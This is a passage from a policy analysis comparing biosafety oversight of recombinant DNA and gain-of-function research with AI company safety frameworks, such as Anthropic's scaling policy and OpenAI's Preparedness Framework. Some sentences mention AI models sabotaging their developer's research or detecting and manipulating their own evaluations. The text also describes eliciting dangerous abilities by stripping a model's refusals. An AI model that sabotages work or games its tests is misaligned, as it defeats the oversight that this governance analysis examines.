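However, the committee would review the virus and the laboratory work. The policy covers research in laboratories that handle biohazards, so training or testing an AI model would not require approval, even if the model could give detailed help with pathogens. An institution may give its committee extra duties, so a university could ask it to review AI projects too. The members would then have to learn about AI or bring in specialists, because the draft requires institutions to appoint them for their ability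 to assess research with biohazards.

This is a small example of reuse. The committees can check some of the physical work that AI makes possible, but they have no authority over the companies that develop the models.

### The AI copies

People concerned about AI took an interest in Asilomar well before the 2023 call for a pause. In 2015 Grace compared the conference with early work on AI safety. Both dealt with unfamiliar risks that experts found hard to estimate. But Grace thought that the dangers of AI were more novel and that the best-known AI researchers were less likely than Berg and his colleagues had been to lead efforts against them. The second difference had narrowed by 2023, when the prominent researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

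#### The 2017 principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, held an invitation-only AI conference at Asilomar. The participants produced 23 voluntary principles on research, ethics and long-term risks, including that researchers and policymakers should cooperate and that AI should benefit as many people as possible.

Thousands of people and organisations signed the principles. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) note that the principles influenced the agenda for later statements on AI ethics, but they also complain that many of the principles are vague. The text gives no details, for instance, of what a "healthy exchange" between researchers and policymakers would involve.

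The 1975 statement was much more specific. A biologist could look up the precautions for a planned experiment in it, and about sixteen months later NIH made those recommendations conditions for grants. An AI developer who signed the 2017 principles did not have to change any particular practice, and no funder could punish a signatory who ignored them.

#### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the same institute published an open letter asking developers to pause training of more powerful systems for six months and use the time to agree on safety protocols. The letter collected more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading developer stopped training.

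The request had several of the features that had worked in 1974. It covered one activity, had a time limit and left people free to continue other AI research. But most of the signatories were asking someone else to stop. Elon Musk, who did have the means to build large models, signed the letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, later that year.

The companies also had more to lose than the biologists did in 1974. A biologist who delayed an experiment might have lost credit for a discovery, whereas an AI developer that paused could lose customers and investors to a rival. Blue and Hogan conclude that the industry's pursuit of profit made a real pause very unlikely. The companies also did not share a main funder that could have made them all stop at once.

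It was also unclear how AI developers would resume work after the six-month pause proposed in 2023. Berg's committee had arranged a meeting to decide which recombinant DNA experiments could continue, and the scientists there could use weakened bacteria and physical containment to reduce the risks. In 2023 there was no comparable method for making a more powerful model safe enough, and no accepted body to decide whether a developer had done so. Both problems might have remained unsolved after six months.

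The letter did have some effect on public debate. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said it was partly meant to get people talking about extreme risks from AI. It did much better at this than at stopping the training of new models.

#### Institutional review of AI research

A university can copy the local committees more directly, because it controls some research money. Stanford tried this in 2020 with its Ethics and Society Review. Applicants for certain AI grants had to describe how their projects might harm society and what they would do about it. A faculty panel read these statements and could ask for changes. The university released the money only after the review was complete.

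The computer scientist Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who ran the programme, reported in 2021 that the panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. In a survey, 58% of the applicants who responded said the process had influenced the design of their project. This is encouraging, but researchers may tend to speak well of a body that reviews their grants, and the survey did not measure whether the changes prevented any harm.

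The table compares these three attempts with the recombinant DNA system.

| Working part of the DNA system | 2017 principles | 2023 letter | Stanford's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific work to stop or change | No | Yes, training beyond GPT-4 | Yes, case by case |
| Clear route to continuing the work | Not needed, since nothing stopped | No | Yes, completion of the review |
| Funder able to enforce the decision | No | No | Yes, for its own grants |
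| Standing review committee | No | No | Yes |
| Companies taking part | Yes, voluntarily | No leading developer paused | No |

Stanford's version most closely resembled NIH's system, but it did not cover the companies that build frontier models. Such a company could create its own review committee with outside members and published minutes, as in NIH's draft, but it would still choose the members and could overrule them. To reproduce the NIH sanction, an outside body would need to control something the company wanted, such as a government contract or access to computing power.

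### The dispute over scientific self-governance

Critics of Asilomar argue that the scientists decided too much by choosing which questions to discuss. The organisers concentrated on laboratory safety and explicitly left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers there, regarded weighing the risks and benefits as a decision for society and told the scientists, "This group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments."

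Blue and Hogan develop this criticism from the work of Ben Hurlbut, who argues that the Asilomar model "gets democracy wrong". He thinks the public should help decide what a technology is for, rather than join in after its developers have settled the question among themselves. If experts define the problem as containment, a citizen who asks whether the research is desirable at all seems off topic.

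Berg agreed that the agenda had been narrow, but he thought this was why the conference succeeded. A few days was enough time to recommend precautions against laboratory accidents but not to settle the ethics of human genetic engineering, and trying to do so might have left the participants with no rules at all.

Walters gives the fullest defence, arguing that because nobody in 1975 had firm evidence about the danger, it was prudent to stop and discuss it before an accident happened. Walters accepts that the guest list was narrow but notes that the national committee later met in public, published its records and took in non-scientists. He estimates that the whole process delayed research by at most two or three years.

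Watson criticized the pause for the opposite reason, later calling it "a silly emotional response". Recombinant DNA has caused no epidemic, but the scientists could not have known in 1974 that it wouldn't, and their precautions make the later safety record harder to interpret. Still, the safe results from *E. coli* experiments suggest that the original fears were exaggerated.

Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by "Asilomar". The conference itself gave the public almost no part in the decision, but the broader system gave it some, partly because Cambridge's council and Califano insisted. Anyone who copies only the conference leaves out the stage at which outsiders gained some influence.

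Blue and Hogan think the AI version repeated the exclusion and made the conflict of interest worse. Publicly funded scientists led the original meeting, while many of the people behind the 2017 principles had a financial interest in AI. Participants at a 2000 anniversary meeting decided that the original model no longer suited biotechnology, because commercial interests had grown and public opinion was more divided. In 2008, Berg warned that this kind of self-governance would come "too late" once corporate scientists dominated a field.

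Blue and Hogan also argue that the institute used speculation about superhuman AI to draw attention away from existing harms, such as surveillance and discrimination. This argument has weakened since 2024, because by late 2026 models could find serious software flaws and new attacks on encryption, and dangerous abilities were no longer a distant possibility. Their objection to who set the agenda still stands, because the people defining a risk can leave others out even when the risk is real.

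The fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar, in February 2025, had a broader agenda and a more varied guest list than the 1975 meeting. About 300 people attended, including social scientists, security specialists and students, and AI in biology was one of the main topics. Participants drew up separate appeals, which they called "entreaties", rather than agreeing on a new set of rules like those of 1975. They widely supported not creating mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, which might escape natural defences. As in 1974, people found it easier to agree on a particular experiment to avoid than on how to govern a whole field.

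## From biosafety levels to AI safety levels

The 1976 rules for recombinant DNA research required stricter containment for more hazardous experiments. Biologists still follow this principle, and in 2023 Anthropic borrowed it for AI models, acknowledging the source.

### How biologists grade containment

The 1976 guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels and depended on the building, the equipment and the way people worked.

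| Level | Laboratory | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary room with open benches | Researchers could pipette by mouth, though mechanical devices were preferable |
| P2 | Limited access during experiments, with a steriliser in the building | No pipetting by mouth |
| P3 | Controlled entry, with air flowing inwards | Open work only inside safety cabinets |
| P4 | Separate building or sealed area with airlocks | Everyone showered before leaving |

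Biological containment used the weakened bacteria discussed at Asilomar. *Appendix I. Biological Containment*, from a later edition of the guidelines, lists two grades for the usual strain of *E. coli*, EK1 and the more restrictive EK2. Researchers combined a level of physical containment with a level of biological containment to suit the experiment.

A government safety manual of the time listed 31 combinations of physical precautions, but the recombinant DNA guidelines set only four levels, partly because nobody could assess the risks accurately enough to justify a finer scale. The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) acknowledged that confidence in the rules rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists", because there was little experience to rely on.

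Today's biosafety levels run from 1 to 4. Level 1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, level 3 is mainly for microbes that can cause serious disease when people breathe them in, and level 4 is for agents such as Ebola virus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) give the details in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*.

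A biosafety level describes a set of precautions, not a microbe. Biologists separately sort microbes into risk groups, which correlate with biosafety levels but are not equivalent to them, according to the University of Illinois. A draft WHO laboratory manual calls it a misconception that a microbe's risk group determines its biosafety level, because the danger also depends on the procedure and the staff's skill. The trade magazine Lab Manager adds volume and concentration to these factors, so two laboratories can properly handle the same organism at different levels.

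### Who assigns the level and who can stop the work

Under the NIH guidelines, the lead researcher proposes a containment level and suitable practices. The institutional biosafety committee must approve many experiments before they start. NIH must also approve some of them, such as cloning genes for extremely potent toxins. Researchers must report accidents such as needlestick injuries to their institution's biosafety officer, according to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026).

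The CDC manual is only guidance, whereas the NIH guidelines bind institutions with NIH funding. A stricter law covers "select agents", a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories that hold them must register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture, which inspect the laboratories and can suspend their registration. In July 2019 the CDC halted select agent research at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, partly because of problems with decontaminating wastewater.

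### The AI Safety Levels of 2023

Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "loosely" on biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models like Claude 2, which could give some information about biological weapons, but too unreliably to be useful. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. The company defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

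Each level had containment measures, which protected the model's weights from theft, and deployment measures, which limited what users could do. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

Anthropic acknowledged a large difference from biology, in that the highest biosafety levels deal with existing pathogens, whereas the higher ASLs were for systems nobody had built. The company therefore postponed defining ASL-4 but promised to do so before training an ASL-3 model. In 2024 it stopped applying the term ASL to models and used it only for sets of safeguards, which is closer to how biologists use biosafety levels.

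OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is nearing one.

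### From a test to a decision

For biological weapons, Anthropic's process has four steps:

1. **Capability test.** Company staff, sometimes with outside experts, test how much the model could help someone make a weapon.
2. **Threshold.** They compare the results with a written description of a dangerous ability.
3. **Safeguard.** If the model reaches the threshold, the company applies the protections listed for it.
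4. **Decision.** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether to go ahead.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. Reaching this threshold calls for the ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, payments to people who report jailbreaks, and security for the model's weights.

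The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, who the policy suggests may number in the hundreds. Anthropic would then apply protections at least as strong as those for the lower threshold to a wider range of uses.

### The end of the unilateral pause

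In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry but will not adopt alone. One executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

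Some conditional promises remain. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors have strong protections, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Anthropic still uses the ASLs for existing safeguards, but now considers fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models.

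The original promise was weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving an Anthropic insider's personal views, notes that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments.

Still, the 2026 rewrite reversed part of the 2023 reasoning. To avoid a "race to the bottom", the first version measured a model's danger without counting what other companies' language models could do. Under the 2026 version, the company can justify going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models already pose similar risks. If that argument is a major part of the case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the decision.

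The strength of this argument depends on the risk. If Anthropic refuses to help someone with a weapon, that person may get the same help from a rival's model, so one company's pause might achieve little. But if thieves could steal Anthropic's model weights, or its own model could sabotage its research, a pause at Anthropic would reduce that danger whatever its rivals did. Laboratory accidents are more like theft and sabotage in this respect, so a biosafety committee has no reason to lower its standards because another laboratory is careless.

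Anthropic did slow down later in the year. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security for the weights and the quality of its alignment work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic could therefore still pause after dropping the promise, but it largely decided when and for how long.

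### A bacterium and a model compared

*Francisella tularensis* causes tularaemia, a disease people can catch by inhaling a small number of bacteria. Laboratories can usually examine patients' samples at level 2 but need level 3 to grow the bacterium. Level 2 is enough for a weakened strain developed as a vaccine.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the biological-weapons threshold. It had not established that the model had done so.

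| | *F. tularensis* grown for research | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Infectious dose, past laboratory infections, available treatments, the planned procedure | Knowledge tests, experts' attempts to get dangerous help, trials with volunteers |
| Source of the standard | CDC and NIH | Anthropic |
| Safeguards | Safety cabinets, controlled entry, inward airflow | Classifiers, limits on access, security for the weights |
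| Who decides | Researcher proposes; the biosafety committee approves genetic engineering | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who outside can overrule | NIH for work under its guidelines; CDC or the Department of Agriculture under the select-agent law | Nobody, under the company's policy |

The evidence about the bacterium comes largely from human infections. Nobody has a comparable record of attacks that used an AI model, so Anthropic has to infer a model's danger from tests of separate skills. Its position is closer to NIH's in 1976 than to a modern biosafety committee's.

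NIH relaxed its rules after experiments with *E. coli* had caused no harm, whereas Anthropic dropped its promise because of competition. In the same month, Anthropic (2026) said it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had reached another threshold, for automating AI research.

### What the copy left out

#### Outside inspection

Anthropic now asks outside experts to review some of its risk reports. These reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review, and reviewers have needed its approval.

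The company can also limit what readers learn. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Outsiders could see that METR had examined the question closely, but could not check much of its reasoning.

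Self-reporting has revealed at least one serious gap. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but a system that relies on self-reporting can miss whatever the company overlooks or chooses not to report.

#### Shared classification

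American laboratories can look up a bacterium in the same manual, but AI developers write their own thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 framework measures a model's help with known biological threats against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's higher threshold gives as an example baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The same model could therefore seem more dangerous under one policy than under the other.

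A company can also change its own standard shortly before having to meet it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It called this a minor revision. A university laboratory that failed to meet a requirement for biosafety level 3 could not rewrite the CDC manual.

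#### A stable hazard

People may get more out of a model's existing weights with better prompts, new tools or extra training, whereas a stored sample of *F. tularensis* does not become more dangerous unless someone alters it. Anthropic's 2023 policy tried to allow for this by counting any ability that someone could add for less than 1% of the model's training cost. It also required new tests every three months.

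In 2024 the company admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that the omissions had posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed work. The current policy also notes that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

The threshold for automating AI research depends even more on prediction. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model did not appear to meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the policy covers the company's expected rate of progress as well as the abilities of a single model. Biosafety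 committees, by contrast, rarely have to decide on precautions for organisms that do not exist yet.

### A starting point for law

Developers can reply that they never meant company policies to replace regulation. Anthropic has said since 2024 that it wanted to offer an example for others to draw on. Its 2026 policy states that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether that case is good enough.

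The reply has some support. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, which can fine them for violations. However, each company sets its own thresholds, so the law does not create a shared scale of danger. It may also discourage companies from making ambitious promises, because they can be fined for breaking them.

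The EU act comes closer to the biosafety system because it lets the European Commission run its own tests on a general-purpose model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it.

Anthropic's chief executive now wants binding rules in the United States too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside AI companies. It would also limit how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI.

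## Gain-of-function oversight and the problem of defining dangerous research

A biosafety committee mainly decides how researchers should contain an experiment. With gain-of-function research, officials must also decide whether anyone should do the experiment, usually before they know what it will produce. The US government has changed its rules for that decision several times since 2012. AI developers have a related problem, because some tests for dangerous abilities involve making a model more dangerous first.

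### The 2011 influenza papers

In the early 2000s, H5N1 bird flu killed an estimated 60% of the people known to have caught it, but there were no confirmed cases of one person infecting another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to spread among mammals. Fouchier's team introduced mutations and passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it could travel through the air. Kawaoka's team put an altered H5 gene into a human flu virus. NIH funded both projects.

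In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The board could not order them to do so. In March 2012 it read revised manuscripts and supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets infected through the air did not die, and members had heard more about how the mutations could help health officials spot dangerous strains. Officials had also found no quick way to give the full papers only to scientists who needed them.

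The Dutch government instead treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export and made him get a licence before he sent the final version to *Science*. But all these decisions came only after the viruses existed and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011.

In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible. The pause ended up lasting a year. That March, the US government issued a policy for research on 15 especially dangerous agents and toxins. Aftergood (2012) noted in *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research* that officials could respond to a risky project by classifying the research or ending its funding.

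### The 2014 pause and the 2017 framework

In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for selected gain-of-function studies of influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, later told *The New York Times* that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them.

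The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, was the only department to replace the pause with a review framework, which it did in December 2017. The framework applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning pathogens that scientists had made more transmissible or virulent and that were likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. Strains that scientists made while developing vaccines or monitoring outbreaks did not count as enhanced.

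A proposal went through five steps:

1. Outside scientists judged its scientific merit for the funding agency, usually NIH.
2. Agency staff decided whether they could reasonably anticipate that the project would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen of this kind.
3. If so, they referred it to a committee in the department with experts in fields such as biosafety, ethics and law.
4. The committee applied eight criteria. For example, the benefits had to justify the risks, and there could be no safer method that would work equally well.
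5. The committee made a recommendation, and the agency decided whether to fund the project and on what conditions.

By early 2023 the committee had reviewed only three projects. Scientists may have rarely proposed such work, or agency staff may have read the definition narrowly at the second step. Outsiders could not tell which, because the agencies did not publish the cases that staff decided not to refer.

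#### The Wuhan coronavirus experiment

One disputed case was an NIH-funded study by EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Researchers inserted spike proteins, which help a virus enter cells, from eight other coronaviruses into a bat virus called WIV1. The modified viruses could infect human cells. Critics thought both the 2014 pause and the 2017 framework should have covered this work. Defenders replied that the original WIV1 could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced it. NIH agreed with the defenders.

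However, a condition of the NIH grant required EcoHealth to stop and tell the agency immediately if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In October 2021, NIH told Congress that some mice infected with a modified virus had become sicker than those given the original, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth said it had reported the data in 2018.

#### The audits

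Two audits in January 2023 criticised the system. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had never defined "reasonably anticipated", the standard for sending projects to full review. It also recommended that the department tell researchers and the public more about how the committee worked and its members' expertise.

The health department's inspector general found that NIH had not monitored EcoHealth's grants effectively. NIH had given EcoHealth little guidance on following the special condition and had not acted promptly when a progress report was almost two years late. The condition was a sensible response to an uncertain forecast, but it depended on the researchers to report their own results and on NIH to notice when they did not.

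### The 2024 policy and the 2025 suspension

In May 2024 the Biden administration combined the rules for dual-use research and enhanced pathogens into one policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. COGR, an association of research universities, said the policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments that institutions and agencies would have to review, and complained of the extra work.

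On 5 May, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work. He also asked for a new policy within 120 days, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. The policy took more than fourteen months, and in the meantime NIH used the definition in Trump's order. The definition's opening sentence, which the University of Maine quotes, covered research on a disease-causing agent or toxin that involved "enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". The rest listed seven outcomes and limited the definition to research that could have significant consequences for society. Unlike the 2017 framework, it did not require the pathogen to be capable of causing a pandemic.

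The US government paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The pause also affected some antibody studies with no direct connection to making pathogens more dangerous.

| Stage | Main action | Known number |
|---|---|---|
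| 2012 moratorium | Researchers paused H5N1 transmission experiments | 39 researchers signed |
| 2014 pause | The White House stopped funding for selected studies | 18 letters to 14 institutions; Collins counted 21 projects |
| 2017 framework | A department committee reviewed referred proposals | 3 projects by early 2023 |
| 2024 policy | Agencies planned wider review | No public count |
| 2025 order | Agencies suspended possible dangerous research | 40 projects |
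| 2026 policy | Agencies kept those projects paused until new reviews could begin | The same 40 projects |

The definition of risky research changed over the years, so these numbers are not directly comparable. Still, the 2025 order stopped far more projects than the 2017 committee reviewed in its first five years.

### The July 2026 policy

The White House science office approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, and the government published it on 28 July. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research with a biological agent if the work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

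- making the agent's effects more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine
- making the agent resistant to useful treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions or serious losses in farming. Researchers routinely adapt human viruses to infect mice so that they can test vaccines, which changes the viruses' host range. Whether the ban covers this work depends mostly on how reviewers judge its possible consequences.

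A project that only might produce one of the outcomes needs review by a single government board. The researcher and a committee at their institution write a risk-benefit assessment and a plan for preventing the prohibited outcomes. The board should make a recommendation within 90 days if practicable, and the funding agency decides. The policy calls the board an "independent third-party" body, although federal agencies set it up and its members include officials.

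Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either category. The board can audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. If a funded project unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of dangerous research, the researcher must stop and report it within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that violate the policy can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years. The policy also directs agencies to treat compliance as a condition that affects payment under the False Claims Act, a fraud law that lets the government recover three times its losses.

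The ban does not cover work at institutions that take no federal money, although the policy strongly encourages them to set up equivalent oversight. Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must also submit a yearly report of any privately funded work in these categories. The policy leaves further controls on private research to a working group of officials and acknowledges that stopping all such research would require new legislation.

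#### The November deadline

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November. The policy gave agencies until 18 October to create the board and until 17 November to issue guidance, and gave institutions until 16 January 2027 to form their own committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that paused projects would stay paused until both the board and the guidance were in place.

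It is not clear whether the agencies met the first two deadlines. According to Harvard Medical School, NIH issued guidance on 13 November for a separate policy on purchases of synthetic DNA. Even if the gain-of-function guidance was also on time, many institutions may not yet have had the committees needed to send projects to the board.

### Supporters and critics of the ban

In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) argues that the policy replaces several complex and subjective rules with "a single, clear standard". According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote that some research is too risky to pursue and that researchers, institutions and funders must all be accountable for reporting it.

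Some supporters of tighter control wanted a more independent reviewer. Moffit's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* argued for moving final approval of risky grants from NIH to an independent commission. The Risky Research Review Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. By contrast, the 2026 policy leaves the final decision to the agency funding the research.

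The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down such broadly defined research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reported similar warnings from infectious-disease experts. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" involving infectious diseases.

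The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long argued for stricter controls, so his doubts about the policy are harder to dismiss as a defence of the profession. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), he said the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". This is a fair criticism of the claim that the policy is clear. As 虎嗅网 points out, the policy largely keeps the wording of Trump's 2025 order. A scientist still cannot tell from the text whether the board will consider the consequences serious enough.

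### Testing an AI model for a dangerous ability

The 2026 policy mostly does not regulate AI. It applies when researchers plan to make or modify a biological agent that a computer helped design. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including the design of new agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person "of concern" takes part. The White House science office will set up a group of officials to monitor AI in biology. The new board therefore has no authority to review a frontier model, and applying the policy more widely to AI would require copying its rules or learning from them.

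An AI developer can test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon by asking it directly. But the model may refuse, and a refusal reveals little about what a thief or a skilled attacker could get from it. The developer can learn more by removing the refusals, giving the model tools such as web search, and sometimes training it further in biology.

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what a malicious group could do with the published weights. The altered model still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. OpenAI published the original weights partly because of this result.

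OpenAI made a more dangerous model to learn what an attacker might produce, much as Fouchier made a more dangerous H5N1 virus to learn what evolution might produce. Both could say that the knowledge would help people prepare. Both also had to guard what they had made, and a description of their methods could help others make it too.

But cancelling the work has different consequences in the two fields. If virologists cancel an experiment, the enhanced virus does not exist unless nature or another laboratory creates it. An AI model, however, may already have the ability that a cancelled test would have measured, without its developer knowing. Once the model's weights are public, many people can afford to train it further, whereas few can run a ferret experiment.

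Accidents also differ between virus research and AI. A virus that infects one laboratory worker can spread from person to person without any further human decision. To cause harm, a stolen model needs a computer and usually someone who wants to misuse it, and a person who gets instructions for a pathogen still has to make it. AI tests can still cause accidents, since a model with internet access could damage real systems during a test of its hacking ability.

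Training a model is often closer to enhancing a pathogen than safety testing is. A company that trains a model to be better at biology, for example to help with drug discovery, may also make it better at helping with weapons. A ban on AI research that aims to produce dangerous abilities could stop safety tests that deliberately produce them, while allowing the training that produced most of the ability as a side effect.

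### Four design problems in AI

#### Predicting the result

Scientists cannot always predict whether an experiment will be dangerous. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine for mice reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even many mice vaccinated against it. A reviewer who considered only their aim would have had little reason to object. To account for such surprises, the 2026 policy covers likely as well as intended results and requires researchers to stop when something unexpected happens.

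AI developers can often predict roughly how much a larger model will improve overall, but they are worse at predicting particular abilities. So a rule covering any training run that could produce a dangerous ability would cover every frontier model. Such a rule might be useful as a trigger for review, but as a ban it would stop all frontier development.

AI regulators can rely less on prediction than regulators of gain-of-function research, because they can test a trained model before its public release and base limits on what it can do. This works for harm that users might cause after release, but less well for theft of the model or harm it might do inside the company, because those dangers begin before release.

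#### Relying on researchers to identify themselves

Under the 2026 policy, a scientist who answers "yes" faces more paperwork and a review that may take 90 days. This gives scientists a reason to answer "no", although the penalties may lead cautious universities to report almost everything. Too many reports would also be a problem, because one board has to review every referred project that agencies are considering for funding.

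The US government's arrangements for frontier models also depend on voluntary cooperation, because the June 2026 executive order lets developers decide whether to share a model before release. But a developer's claims about a model could be easier to check than a virologist's claims about an experiment. An outside tester with access to the same model can repeat a test within days, often at little cost, while a board is unlikely to repeat an animal experiment to check what a virologist wrote on a form. A government with the access and staff to run such tests could therefore rely less on developers' own reports.

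#### Reviewers with a stake in the work

NIH funded the H5N1 experiments and later decided which proposals to refer for review under the 2017 framework. It may have judged them honestly, but finding a project too dangerous could embarrass the agency that had funded similar work. Texas A&M Bush School's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) argues that an overseer should be separate from any agency that funds, conducts or promotes life-science research. It cites air travel and nuclear power as fields with this kind of oversight.

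In AI, the developer usually has the conflict of interest, because companies run many of the tests themselves and lose money if the results delay a release. Their stake is more direct than NIH's was. A government agency could judge the results more independently, but an administration that wants American companies to lead in AI also has a reason to avoid delays. The Bush School's separation principle therefore suits AI at least as well as biology.

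#### Privately funded work

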